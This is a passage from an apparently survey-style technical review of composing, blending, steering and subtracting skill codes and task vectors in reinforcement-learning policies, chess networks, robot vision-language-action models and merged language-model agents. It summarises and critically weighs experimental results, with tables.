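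The rule guarantees a return at least as high as the best known policy's, in this case at least 12, but not the highest possible return. A policy trained on letters and parcels together might collect eight of each.

The guarantee is also about maximizing reward, which may not accomplish the intended task. For example, adding rewards for standing at two different doors doesn't make an agent visit both, because it earns more by staying at one than by walking between them. To handle sequences, Barreto and colleagues give each combined skill a "stop" action that ends it, after which a higher-level learner picks new weights. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a task in which an agent must first avoid something and later approach it, which requires changing the weights.

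The method needs a value function for every known skill under every skill's reward, so ten skills require a hundred. The features must also be able to express the desired reward, but the theory does not guarantee that they can.

### Codes that add up to tasks

Addition can mean "do both tasks" if training enforces it. In *Plan Arithmetic* (Devin, Geng and colleagues, 2019), a network g turns the first and last observations of a demonstration into a code, the compositional plan vector. The policy receives the code of the demonstration minus the code of what it has done so far:

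π(a | o_t, g(demonstration) − g(progress up to t)).

One training penalty makes the codes of two parts of a demonstration add up to the code of the whole. If the task is to take a red cube out of a box and put a yellow one in, then subtracting the code for "red out" from the code for the whole task after the first half should leave the code for "yellow in". Another penalty makes two demonstrations of the same task have similar codes. The policy learns by imitating the demonstrated actions.

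The main test was a small crafting game with five skills, such as chopping down a tree or building a house. Training used tasks of up to four skills. The researchers then gave the policy the sum of the codes from two separate demonstrations, and counted a success only if it completed both tasks. The policy had never received summed codes in training. The table gives success rates.

| Version | One demonstration, 4 skills | One demonstration, 8 skills | Sum, 1 + 1 skills | Sum, 2 + 2 skills | Sum, 4 + 4 skills |
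|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73% | 40% | 76% | 64% | 30% |
| Without the penalty on sums | 68% | 44% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Without subtracting progress | 61% | 28% | 60% | 47% | 23% |

The version in the second row followed single demonstrations about as well as the full method but almost never succeeded on a sum of tasks, so good ordinary performance doesn't show that codes can be added. Even with the full method, a sum of two tasks succeeded about ten percentage points less often than one demonstration with the same total number of skills.

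In a simulated pick-and-place task, by contrast, subtracting progress mattered most. The full method completed 56% of sums of two one-skill tasks, compared with 52% without either penalty and 9% without the subtraction. So no single ingredient makes codes add up in every setting.

A sum doesn't record order, because "red out" plus "yellow in" equals "yellow in" plus "red out". The policy has to infer from the scene that the box must be empty first. When the scene doesn't settle the order, the code can't specify it.

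### Blending two codes

A user might also want a behavior halfway between two skills. In *Scaling simulation-to-real transfer by learning composable robot skills*, Julian, Heiden and colleagues (2018) tested this on a Sawyer robot arm. They trained the policy in simulation with a reward for each skill plus, as in ASE, a reward for making the code easy to infer.

For reaching, the researchers trained on eight target positions at the corners of a box. Gradually changing the code from one target's to another's moved the gripper smoothly between them, and they used this to draw a U shape. For pushing a block, they trained four directions (up, down, left and right) and averaged the codes of neighbouring directions to push diagonally. The block usually ended up somewhere between the two trained goals, but they could not easily predict how far or in what direction it would go, and the behaviour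 was unreliable for half of the in-between goals they tried.

Julian and colleagues had more success in simulation when they searched over sequences of the four original codes. The search found ways to push the block anywhere between the trained goals, and to some places up to 20 cm beyond them. These plans did not transfer reliably to the real robot. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of simulating contact and partly to the unevenness of the code space, where equal steps may not produce equal changes in behaviour.

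*PADL* (Juravsky, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lets users choose a code by describing a movement in words. It trains one network to encode motion clips and another to encode their captions, so that a clip and its caption get nearly the same code. The codes again lie on a unit sphere. Averaging two codes at right angles would give a vector of length 0.71, inside the sphere, so *PADL* blends codes by spherical interpolation, which moves along the surface.

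Interpolating between "walk forward" and a command for sprinting gave intermediate speeds, and interpolating between walking and crouched walking gave intermediate heights. Other pairs of commands gave no sensible blend. Even small changes in wording could make the policy perform the wrong movement. The command "right slash" worked, but "right slash with sword" produced a slash to the left.

In both studies, blending worked best for quantities that vary continuously, such as position, speed and height. Rocca and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mixed weights, where walking and running blended far better than dances. A likely reason is that training rewards the policy for its behavior under the codes of actual skills but doesn't specify what it should do under codes halfway between them.

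### Behavioural foundation models

A behavioural foundation model is a policy pretrained without a particular task, so that a user can later request behaviour for a wide range of rewards. The usual design learns features φ(s) of each state and defines each reward as φ(s) · z, where the skill code z is the list of reward weights. It trains a single network on successor features for all z at once, with a policy π(a | s, z) trained to earn the reward for each z.

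A simple way to learn the features is to predict future states in compressed form, but the features can then become nearly identical to one another. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found that adding a penalty that keeps them distinct makes this approach competitive with more complex ones.

To request a behaviour, the user supplies recorded states with the reward that each should earn. Linear regression then finds the code whose reward comes closest:

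z_r = the z that minimises the average of (r(s) − φ(s) · z)².

If the features can express the reward exactly and pretraining has worked perfectly, the policy for z_r is optimal. Researchers call this method "zero-shot" because it needs no further training. But *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it needs data labelled with rewards, so it can't handle a first attempt at a task the agent has no information about.

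The regression can also fail. If the features describe only a robot's speed and height, a reward for raising its left arm may not correlate with either. The best fit is then a code close to zero, which gives the policy no useful instruction. The regression may also fail if the recorded data contain few of the states that earn reward.

### Searching for a better code

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether the frozen policy could do better with a different code from the one regression selects. They tested four behavioral foundation models on 64 tasks, 45 for a simulated humanoid and the rest for simpler bodies, and found better codes for all four models.

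Their more reliable method, Lookahead Latent Adaptation (LoLA), starts at z_r and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw several codes from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the current best guess.
2. Run the policy with each code from the same starting state for 100 or 250 steps, and add up the rewards. An estimate of the later rewards from the pretrained model completes the score.
3. Compare each score with the average of the others, and move the centre towards codes that did better and away from those that did worse.

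If four codes score 50, 60, 70 and 100, the last beats the average of the other three by 40, so the centre moves most strongly towards it. Poupart and colleagues used the same policy-gradient principle to compute a steering vector, but here it adjusts a code that the policy was already trained to use. A code has hundreds of entries, compared with millions of weights in the policy network.

Within 20 episodes, LoLA raised returns by about 10% for the simpler bodies and about 40% for the humanoid. In one humanoid task, moving while staying low, the return rose from 48 to 247 after ten episodes. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoLA made performance worse at first, and the humanoid quickly lost its skills and did not regain them soon after.

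LoLA has to restart the agent from arbitrary earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but usually impractical with a physical robot. An alternative, Residual Latent Adaptation (ReLA), avoids this. It trains a small network to estimate the part of the return that the features miss, then follows the gradient of the corrected estimate with respect to z. ReLA reached similar returns for the simpler bodies after 300 episodes, but its performance sometimes dropped before it improved.

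To find the source of the original shortfall, the researchers searched for codes using either the true reward or the regression's approximation of it. The true reward consistently led to better results, so much of the loss comes from translating the reward into a code. But searching with the approximate reward also helped in some cases, which means the pretrained policies were not fully optimal even for the rewards their own codes described.

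This is good evidence that a code space can be easier to search than a space of weights, and evidence against relying on the linear formula to find the right code. Research on better formulas continues, for example in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026). *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) searches the code space for a collection of different, successful behaviours instead of a single best one.

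### Learning codes from mixed recordings

A model that learns skills from recordings may also learn the mistakes in them. Earlier methods compressed every short stretch of behaviour into a code, so failed attempts took up as much of the code space as useful ones.

In *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Anakewat, Osa and Harada (2026) weight each 20-step stretch in proportion to e^(A/λ), where A is its estimated advantage, or how much better it is than what usually follows from the same state. With λ = 0.5, a stretch whose advantage is higher by 1 counts about seven times as much. A second term, weighted the same way, rewards the policy for making its codes distinguishable. A high-level policy then learns to choose a new eight-number code every 20 steps.

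The table compares this method, QDOS, with SUPE, an earlier method that treats all stretches equally. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the ± values show variation between training runs.

| Task | SUPE | QDOS, weaker diversity term | QDOS, stronger diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot pushes a ball to a goal | 27 ± 31 | 73 ± 31 | 80 ± 10 |
| Four-legged robot crosses a large maze | 83 ± 21 | 86 ± 6 | 96 ± 6 |
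| Humanoid crosses a maze | 97 ± 6 | 97 ± 6 | 100 ± 0 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen, mixed recordings | 85 ± 13 | 100 ± 0 | 83 ± 29 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen, partial recordings | 83 ± 15 | 86 ± 25 | 83 ± 30 |
| Robot arm with drawers and locks | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |

Only the ball task shows a large improvement. On the other tasks, either SUPE was already close to the maximum or the difference is small compared with the variation, and there were only a few runs (three according to the results table, five according to the text). The best strength for the diversity term also differed between tasks, so reporting the best result for each task would exaggerate the gain. The diversity term did not help on recordings of clean pick-and-place movements.

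Anakewat and colleagues report that moving gradually between two codes in the maze changed the robot's direction or speed smoothly, but they give no measurements. Another offline method, from *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sorts short action sequences into a fixed number of separate codes according to their effect on the agent, and a controller turns the chosen code back into movements. These codes are simple to choose from, but they can't be blended because there are no directions or halfway points between them.

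### Policies trained without a code

The main drawback of this approach is that skills must be built in before anyone needs them. The maze network and most current VLAs have no input z, so the methods in this section cannot steer them. Their owners would have to pretrain them again, with enough varied data or simulated experience for the codes to represent meaningful skills.

Some methods partly avoid the need to build adjustable skills in during pretraining. Kobayashi and colleagues' metacontroller, for example, added codes to a sequence model that was already frozen. For policies that refine random numbers into movements, *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) treats those numbers as a code, although nobody designed them as one, and looks for regions that produce different ways of doing a task. This can work only if the policy already does the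 task in more than one way, whereas training with a code can reward the policy for learning several ways.

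## Whether directions can be combined without damaging other skills

Having several skill directions is useful only if applying one doesn't interfere with another or damage other skills. The Option Keyboard guarantees that its policy for a combination of known rewards earns at least as much as the best single policy, but vectors added to activations or weights have no such guarantee. In a 2026 experiment on a chess network, vectors for three tactics worked better together than separately. In a robot policy tested the same year, however, removing one skill usually damaged several others, and removing three left the robot unable to do any of its tasks.

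### Adding three chess tactics

Poupart and colleagues steered Maia-1500, a frozen network that predicts the moves of human players rated about 1500. They used puzzles on three tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. In a skewer, the more valuable piece is in front, and moving it exposes the piece behind.

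For each of three tactics, they rewarded the network for solving 40 puzzles and computed a PGS vector from the policy gradient. They scaled each vector to an action KL of 0.1, then added all three without further adjustment.

They scored the result on new puzzles. If L_m(S) is the average of −ln(probability of the solution) on puzzles for tactic m when the set of vectors S is active, the gain is

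g_m(S) = L_m(no vectors) − L_m(S).

The isolated gain is the average gain across the three tactics when only the matching vector is active. The composed gain is the same average when all three vectors are active. Minimum retention is the lowest value of g_m(S)/g_m(m alone) across every tactic m and every combination S of two or three vectors.

The table includes LoRA, which learns low-rank weight changes like those in PSEC, and ReFT, which learns a low-rank change to the activations.

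| Method | Numbers stored | Isolated gain | Composed gain | Minimum retention | Combined action KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGS | 1,152 | 0.403 | 0.804 | 1.53 | 0.69 |
| ReFT | 9,288 | 0.378 | 0.761 | 1.49 | 0.66 |
| LoRA | 46,080 | 0.378 | 0.803 | 1.56 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 663,552 | 0.382 | 0.807 | 1.58 | 0.67 |

A gain of 0.403 multiplies a solution's probability by e^0.403, or about 1.5, and a gain of 0.804 multiplies it by about 2.2. A solution that started at 20% would rise to 30% with its own vector and to 45% with all three.

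PGS did about as well as LoRA with one-fortieth of the storage. The methods otherwise differ little, so the combination seems to succeed because of the three tactics rather than PGS. Versions of Maia for weaker and stronger players gave similar results, with minimum retentions of 1.57 and 1.61 for PGS.

### Cooperation or a shared tendency

If the pin and skewer vectors had no effect on fork puzzles, the retention for forks would be 1. The composed gain is twice the isolated gain, so on average a tactic gained about as much from the other two vectors as from its own.

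The tactics may support each other, for instance because detecting a pin helps the network find a fork. A simpler explanation is that all three vectors share a component that makes the network more likely to play the winning move in any puzzle. Every puzzle has a winning move that a player rated 1500 may overlook, so a vector that favours forcing moves could help with all of them.

The action KL offers some evidence that the three vectors change the action probabilities in similar ways. For small changes, action KL grows with the square of the change's strength. Each vector alone gives a value of about 0.1, so combining three vectors with unrelated effects would give about 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, while combining three identical vectors would give about 3² × 0.1 = 0.9. The measured value of 0.69 is closer to 0.9. This is an inference from the reported values, and the formula is only approximate for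 changes this large.

A retention above 1 shows that the vectors are compatible, but not that three separate skills cooperate. Testing the fork vector alone on pin puzzles would help settle whether they do, as would strengthening a single vector until its action KL reaches 0.69 and seeing whether it matches the combination. Poupart and colleagues report neither test.

Even compatible tactics can interfere if their vectors are added in the wrong layer. When the researchers added the vectors only in the policy head, the last part of the network, the isolated gain was 0.093 but the composed gain was −0.082. The three vectors each helped on average, but together they made the network worse than it was without steering. Their combined action KL was 0.64, so they also overlapped heavily, which shows that overlap alone doesn't make a sum helpful. Perhaps adding a constant vector so close to the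 output favours much the same moves in every position, and adding three overshoots.

The experiment also did not test skills unrelated to the three tactics. The test positions all came from puzzles, and the researchers point out that puzzle scores don't measure playing strength. The steered network might play quiet positions or endgames worse.

### Subtracting skills from a robot policy

An operator may want to remove one unsafe or outdated skill from a robot and keep the rest. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether subtracting a task vector can do this.

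They used MergeVLA, a vision-language-action model with about 1.4 billion weights that can do all ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal. For each task, they fine-tuned an expert from a shared base model to get a task vector τ, then subtracted ατ from the weights of the ten-task policy. Once the vectors exist, the subtraction takes less than a second and needs no data.

The researchers then ran every edited policy 20 times on each of the ten tasks. Retention here covers the nine skills that an edit did not target. The last two columns come from a second test with new starting states, for which the researchers chose a separate strength for each skill.

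| Skill subtracted | Success at that skill, α = 1 | Average retention of the other nine, α = 1 | Chosen α | Retention from new starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0% | 44% | 0.75 | 78% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 0% | 64% | 1 | 65% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 5% | 51% | 1 | 48% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 0% | 65% | 1 | 65% |
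| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 15% | 64% | 1.25 | 4% |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 100% | 44% | – | – |
| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 30% | 10% | – | – |
| Turn on the stove | 100% | 37% | – | – |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Wang and colleagues counted a skill as removed if its success rate fell to 20% or less. By that measure, they removed five skills while partly keeping the others. Two more edits reduced success on every task to 0%, and the remaining three failed to remove the target skill. In one of those three, the researchers subtracted the vector for turning on the stove, but the robot still turned it on every time and kept only 37% of its success on other tasks.

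The second test used the smallest strength that had completely removed each of the five skills. The removal was reliable, with all five skills staying at 0% from the new starting states. Average retention of the other skills was 52%. Four of the five edits reduced at least one other skill to zero, and the fifth, the drawer edit, cut one to 35%.

The usable range of α can be narrow. In the cream-cheese row, raising α from 1 to 1.25 finished removing the skill but lowered retention of the other skills from 64% to 4%. The new starting states probably didn't cause this, because retention hardly changed for the three skills whose strength stayed at 1. All eight edits that the researchers tried at α = 1.5 reduced their targets to 0%, including those for the resistant skills, but the policies could no longer do the other tasks either.

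Removing several skills at once worked much worse than removing one. The researchers subtracted the sum of k vectors, scaled by α = 1/√k. Because the vectors are almost at right angles, this scaling keeps the total change about as long as a single vector. Subtracting the drawer and wine-bottle vectors together reduced the average success rate of the other skills to 10%. Subtracting three or more vectors reduced the success rate of every skill to 0%.

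Making the two vectors exactly orthogonal didn't help. With the vectors at full strength, the policy still failed completely. At half strength, it kept the one other skill tested, but it also kept 15% to 35% of its success at the skills the vectors were meant to remove.

### Damage to the other skills

The drawer task vector lowered success at opening the drawer from 100% to 0%, whereas a random vector of the same length lowered it to 75%, so the choice of direction mattered for removing the skill. However, the random vector also lowered success at the top-drawer task from 95% to 40%, so some of the damage to other skills may come from disturbing the weights in any direction.

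The cosine between two task vectors can be computed without running the robot, but it did not help predict the damage. Among 56 combinations of an edited skill and a tested skill, the correlation between the cosine and the damage was −0.03. The ten skills' task vectors were nearly perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine of 0.011 across all pairs, yet many edits severely harmed other skills.

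Directions at right angles can still affect the same behaviour. If an output is w₁x + w₂x, raising w₁ and raising w₂ are changes at right angles, but raising either weight by the same amount has the same effect on the output. The cosine compares which weights the directions change, but the damage to other skills depends on how the network uses those weights.

Another measure compares how much a small step in the subtraction direction shifts the network's activations on the target task with how much it shifts them on the other tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, it predicted fairly well which skills subtraction would remove, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But it didn't predict damage to the other skills, and on LIBERO-Spatial the one skill that subtraction removed had the lowest score.

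The skills are at least partly separable, because other methods removed the drawer skill with less damage to other skills. The table compares methods from the same new starting states.

| Method | Opening the middle drawer | Average success at the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 93% |
| Subtracting the task vector | 0% | 74% |
| Training against the drawer task alone | 0% | 0% |
| Training against it while training on the others | 0% | 88% |
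| Training again without the drawer task | 0% | 96% |

The fourth row shows Gradient-Difference. A similar method, NegGrad+, did worse than subtraction, at 66%, so access to data from the other tasks doesn't guarantee a better result. This comparison covers only one skill.

### A hidden skill

To test whether the subtraction had erased the drawer skill, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the edited policy on that task again. After 250 training steps, it succeeded in 85% of trials, while the base model, trained in the same way, still succeeded in none. By 500 steps, both succeeded in at least 95% of trials.

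The researchers interpret this to mean that the edit hid the skill without deleting it. But the base model is a weak comparison, because it had never learned the drawer task and seems to have started with an untrained action head. The edited policy could already control the arm and do other tasks, which might have helped it learn faster even if the drawer skill was gone. A policy that had learned only the other nine tasks would have been a better comparison. Either way, this edit would not reliably prevent a robot from regaining a dangerous skill.

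### Why the outcomes differ

The size of the edits is part of the explanation. Poupart and colleagues limited each vector to an action KL of 0.1, while Wang and colleagues set no comparable limit. Smaller robot edits did less damage. With α lowered from 1 to 0.75, the drawer vector still removed the skill, and average success at three other tasks rose from 38% to 75%. But size in weight space can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting two skills did far more harm than subtracting one, even though the total change in the weights was about the same size.

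Adding a vector can also do at least as much harm as subtracting one. Adding the drawer vector to the robot policy lowered its success at opening the drawer to 50%. Adding it together with the vector for putting the bowl on the stove lowered success on the two tasks to 0% and 5%. The policy could already do both tasks almost perfectly, so adding the vectors may have overshot. The chess network still had room to improve, because it imitates players who miss tactics.

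The overlap between skills may explain more, because it could help the chess network and harm the robot. If three chess tactics need the same general push, adding their vectors strengthens something they all use. Subtracting one robot task's vector, however, would weaken a grasp that another task also needs. This is an inference, but results from the other LIBERO suites fit it. In LIBERO-Object, where every task involves putting an item in a basket, subtracting one task's vector left average success at the others at only 6%. For the longer tasks, which share many steps, it was 12%.

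Two other VLAs showed a similar pattern. On LIBERO-Goal, average success on the other tasks after subtraction was 51% for OpenVLA and 55% for π0.5, but on the longer tasks it was only 3% for π0.5. Wang and colleagues treat shared behaviour as a hypothesis because they didn't measure how much any two tasks overlap.

The experiments also score success differently. In chess, the score depends on one move in a recorded position, so a mistake can't affect the next position, whereas a robot's mistakes accumulate over an episode.

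A further robot test shows that a score for single actions can be misleading. Subtracting the drawer vector raised the error in predicting demonstrated actions by 0.09, while adding the drawer and bowl vectors raised it by only 0.05. Yet the robot could still put the wine bottle on the cabinet in 90% of trials after the subtraction, and in none after the addition.

So the chess result might look worse over whole games, and the robot result might look better if the edits changed the actions less. Playing full games with the steered network and measuring action KL for the robot edits would make the two experiments easier to compare. The robot results are also uncertain because the main tests used one training run. When the researchers trained the drawer expert twice more, subtracting its vector at α = 1 left drawer-task success at 70% in one run and 5% in the other.

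### Changes that averaging dilutes

Weight changes learned by reinforcement learning can cause another problem when combined. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to merge three language-model agents into one. All three started from the same model with seven billion weights. Through reinforcement learning, one had learned to write code, one to use software tools and one to work with long texts.

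Training changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's weights by more than 0.00001, so its task vector was sparse, with most entries zero. Training changed 46.2% of the tool agent's weights and 54.3% of the memory agent's, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a sparse task vector. Depending on the agent, 6% to 48% of the changed weights were unchanged in both of the other agents.

Averaging shrinks these unique changes. If a weight increases by 0.03 in one agent and stays the same in the other two, the average change is 0.01. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. When they added only one agent's unique changes to the original model, it improved at that agent's tasks and hardly got worse at the others. Shrinking the same changes to a third of their size sharply reduced the improvement.

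Their repair, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), treats each weight separately:

- If no agent changed the weight, it stays as it was.
- If one agent changed it, RAM keeps the whole change.
- If two or three agents changed it, RAM averages their changes.

A second version, RAM+, also enlarges the unique changes to make up for what averaging takes away from the shared ones. It multiplies them by

λ = 1 + 0.1 × min(ρ, 2),

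where ρ is the number of an agent's shared changes divided by the number of its unique ones. The coding agent shares about 94% of its changes, so its ρ is about 15, the cap of 2 applies, and λ is 1.2. For the memory agent, ρ is about 1.1 and λ is 1.11.

The table gives the average of four test scores in each area. "Specialist" is the agent trained for that area. DARE is an earlier method that randomly drops many of the weight changes and enlarges the rest.

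| Model | Coding | Tools | Long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Specialist | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 |

RAM+ matched or slightly beat the specialist in each area. It improved on task arithmetic most in tool use and hardly at all in coding. RAM+'s advantage over RAM may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried several values for the 0.1 multiplier and reported the best result on the same tests.

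The memory agent alone scored 40.8 on the coding tests, as high as the coding specialist, so the agents had probably learned something in common that helps with both memory and coding. As in chess, the merged model's success therefore doesn't prove that separate skills work together.

It is doubtful whether the repair would work for robots. When Wang and colleagues used DARE to add the drawer and bowl vectors to their base model, the robot failed at both tasks, although the drawer vector alone had given 95% success at its task. Averaging protected their multitask policy. When they added half of each vector, the robot succeeded at the two tasks in 90% and 100% of trials, compared with 0% and 5% when they added both in full. RAM also depends on each skill's unique changes having little effect on other skills. Yuan and colleagues found that this was true in language models, but in the robot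 policy, even task vectors almost at right angles often damaged other skills.

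## Whether directions carry over to new environments and situations

Researchers usually compute a skill direction from a small sample, such as one maze or a few football matches, and then hope to use it more widely. Whether it "carries over" depends on what changes:

- The state: the agent stands on another square of the same maze, or the bowl starts elsewhere on the same table.
- The layout: the walls or furniture are in different places, but the task is the same.
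- The opponent or partner: other agents in the environment behave differently.
- The task or environment: the robot has to do something else, or moves from a simulator to a real building.

A direction's success under one kind of change is weak evidence that it will succeed under others. For example, the cheese vector worked on most squares of the maze it was computed from but failed in mazes where the cheese was in a different place.

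### New states

A constant vector always has to cope with new states, because the observation changes at every step and the vector doesn't. Wei, in *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a student project for MIT's PRIMES programme, illustrates the difficulty with a key vector. The agent lives in a small grid world and needs a key to open a door. Wei computes the key vector in the same way as the cheese vector, on the agent's starting square. With made-up activations for the grid with and without the key, it is

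[3, 4, 1, 2] − [1, 1, 0, 2] = [2, 3, 1, 0].

As with the cheese vector, subtraction is exact only on the starting square. Suppose that after one step the activation is [4, 2, 1, 3] with the key and [3, 0, 1, 2] without it. Subtracting the key vector from the starting square gives [2, −1, 0, 3], which matches neither activation and includes a negative value that a ReLU could never output, so the arithmetic no longer predicts what the agent will do.

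Wei reports that the agent avoided the key even after the key had moved. The observation is preliminary, since the presentation gives no success rates and lists replicating the maze results in the new environment as future work. The agent also sees only part of its surroundings, and when the key is out of view, subtracting the vector removes a signal that isn't there.

Robot experiments provide better evidence about new states. Wang and colleagues' edits still removed the skills they targeted when robots started from new states, and COAST raised success on object layouts that Miao and colleagues had not used to build its filters.

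### New mazes

In 2023, Turner, a co-author of the maze study, looked for a second vector in the same network. A colleague had noticed that the agent was more strongly drawn to the top right when the last reachable square on that side was closer to the corner of the picture. Turner therefore took a maze, opened a corridor to the corner, and left the cheese and the agent where they were. The top-right vector is the difference in activations at the layer used for the cheese vector:

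v = h(with the corridor) − h(original maze).

Without steering, the agent sometimes ended up in a dead end instead of at the cheese or the corner. Adding the vector with α = 1 fixed this in several mazes. In one of them, α = 0.5 had a minor effect and α = 5 did little more than α = 1. At α = 20, the agent became much more likely to move down or left from every square, the opposite of the intended effect. In a small maze, adding the vector changed nothing.

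Turner then added a vector from one maze while the agent was in another. In one target maze, the agent went to the top-right corner as intended. In a second, the same vector made it go up and then right, but not quite to the corner. A vector from a small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger one.

That last failure suggests that the vector partly encodes a position in the picture. Positions in the edited layer roughly match positions in the picture, so the corner of a small maze may line up with a more central part of a large one. If so, the top-right vector doesn't generalise much better than the cheese vector, and it works in more mazes because their top-right corners are in similar places, while the cheese can be anywhere. No experiment has tested this explanation.

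Turner also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. The effects were roughly additive, so the agent tended to ignore the cheese and head for the corner. Turner describes this control as limited but substantial. The evidence is mainly maps of the agent's action probabilities in individual mazes, so it is unclear how often the transfer or the combination succeeds.

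### New opponents

In football, the pitch stays the same, but the other team can change what happens after every pass. Poupart and colleagues used four frozen team policies with different styles of play. In their main test, they tried to make the team that relied on pressing its opponents complete more passes. The table gives averages per match against a copy of the same team, with standard deviations between matches after the ± sign.

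| Method | Passes attempted | Passes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.8 ± 7.7 | 6.0 ± 4.6 |
| Random vector | 17.8 ± 11.5 | 5.6 ± 6.6 |
| PGS | 64.0 ± 31.0 | 29.8 ± 16.0 |
| ReFT | 26.0 ± 13.1 | 16.0 ± 13.5 |
| LoRA | 56.4 ± 23.8 | 32.0 ± 17.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 ± 11.9 | 4.8 ± 6.5 |

The team completed about 47% of its attempted passes both with and without PGS, so the vector made the team pass more often but no more accurately. The effect also varied a lot from match to match.

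To test transfer, the researchers computed three vectors for the pressing team, each from its matches against a different opponent. They used each vector against all four teams without refitting. Every vector raised the average number of completed passes against every opponent. Against the attacking passing team, the three vectors gave averages of 28.2, 29.8 and 40.0. The vector from the matches with the most passing worked best against every opponent, so the results depended on the matches used for fitting as well as the test opponent.

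This is good evidence that one team's passing vector can still work when the opponent changes, but it doesn't show that the same method works for every team. In further tests, Poupart and colleagues computed a passing vector for each team, either from its own matches or from those of the defensive passing team, which passed the most. The table shows completed passes per match.

| Steered team | No steering | Vector from its own matches | Vector from the defensive team's matches |
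|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive passing | 116.0 ± 28.0 | 133.6 ± 70.3 | – |
| Flank passing | 70.2 ± 14.8 | 28.2 ± 14.3 | 53.0 ± 16.3 |
| Attacking passing | 49.2 ± 21.5 | 64.4 ± 24.3 | 49.0 ± 15.8 |
| Pressing | 6.0 ± 4.6 | 12.0 ± 10.0 | 7.8 ± 5.3 |

The flank team's average number of completed passes fell from 70.2 to 28.2 after completed passes were rewarded. The drop is large compared with the spread between matches, even though each average covers only five matches. Poupart and colleagues say that the result of steering depends on the team, the target behaviour and the matches used for fitting, but this doesn't explain why the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. The pressing team's gain was also much smaller here than in the main test.

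The method is also sensitive to the discount factor γ, which sets how much credit an action gets for later passes. In another test on the pressing team, γ = 0.25 gave 29.8 completed passes, but values of 0.9 and above gave 7.2 to 9.0, compared with 7.4 without steering. A completed pass usually follows soon after the decision to make it, so a high γ may give too much credit to unrelated earlier actions.

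Winning may transfer less well than a style of play. The researchers also fitted a vector to improve the pressing team's goal difference against the defensive passing team. The average rose from −1.0 to +0.2 against that opponent, but fell from +0.2 to −0.4 against a copy of the pressing team. With so few goals, both changes could be noise. Still, a vector fitted to one opponent's weaknesses would plausibly be less useful against a team without them.

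In the main test, all players on the steered team used the same policy and received the same vector. None of these tests changed the teammates, so it is unknown whether one steered player could work with teammates who use a different policy.

### New tasks and real buildings

A robot may need the same adjustment, such as moving faster, in many tasks. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) steered two frozen vision-language-action models, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, on the LIBERO benchmark. They tested the steering on new starting states, then on new tasks from the same suite, and finally on a different suite. Control transferred in some conditions and weakened in others as the tasks became less alike.

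Their method doesn't use a single direction. They record activations in the action expert and sort them by the speed of the resulting movement. They then pair slow activations with fast ones so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. When the robot is about to move slowly, the method finds the recorded slow activation nearest to the current one, h, looks up its fast partner h*, and replaces h with

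(1 − α)h + αh*.

The push therefore depends on the robot's current state. Khayatan and colleagues compared it with two kinds of fixed vector, a contrast vector and one from a linear regression that predicts speed. The fixed vectors were unreliable, and those meant to increase speed often changed it in the same direction as those meant to decrease it. *DiMaS* raised and lowered speed in both models and mostly preserved task success.

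The comparison with the contrast vector isn't entirely fair, because the researchers added that vector to the vision-language part of the model, not the action expert. But they tried the regression vector in both places, so the location can't explain all of the difference. These results make it doubtful that one vector for "faster" will work across many robot tasks, although they don't rule it out for other models.

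A direction can also keep its effect in a new task without being useful there. When Khayatan and colleagues reduced the arm's vertical movement on LIBERO-Object, the gripper stayed too low to lift objects into the basket.

One fixed vector transferred from simulation to the real world. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) steered a policy that follows written instructions through a building and sometimes reasons in words before it acts. The vector, an average difference computed in simulation, makes the policy reason more often. Changing the look of the images had cut how often it reasoned from 12% to 3%. The vector raised this to 20–100%, depending on the strength, while a random vector left it at 3% or less.

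The researchers then used the same vector, without recomputing it, in over 40 real-world trials across eight scenes. They first ran the policy unmodified. If it made a wrong choice without correcting itself, or got stuck in a loop, an operator turned the vector on with α = 3. The researchers report a significant improvement in success. However, the vector was applied only to runs that were already failing, so it could only raise the success rate, and the trials can't show whether it would have made successful runs fail. A person also had to notice each failure.

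### Training directions to mean the same thing everywhere

If directions found after training are unreliable in new environments, an alternative is to train the policy and its skill codes so that each direction keeps the same meaning. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) did this for agents in mazes.
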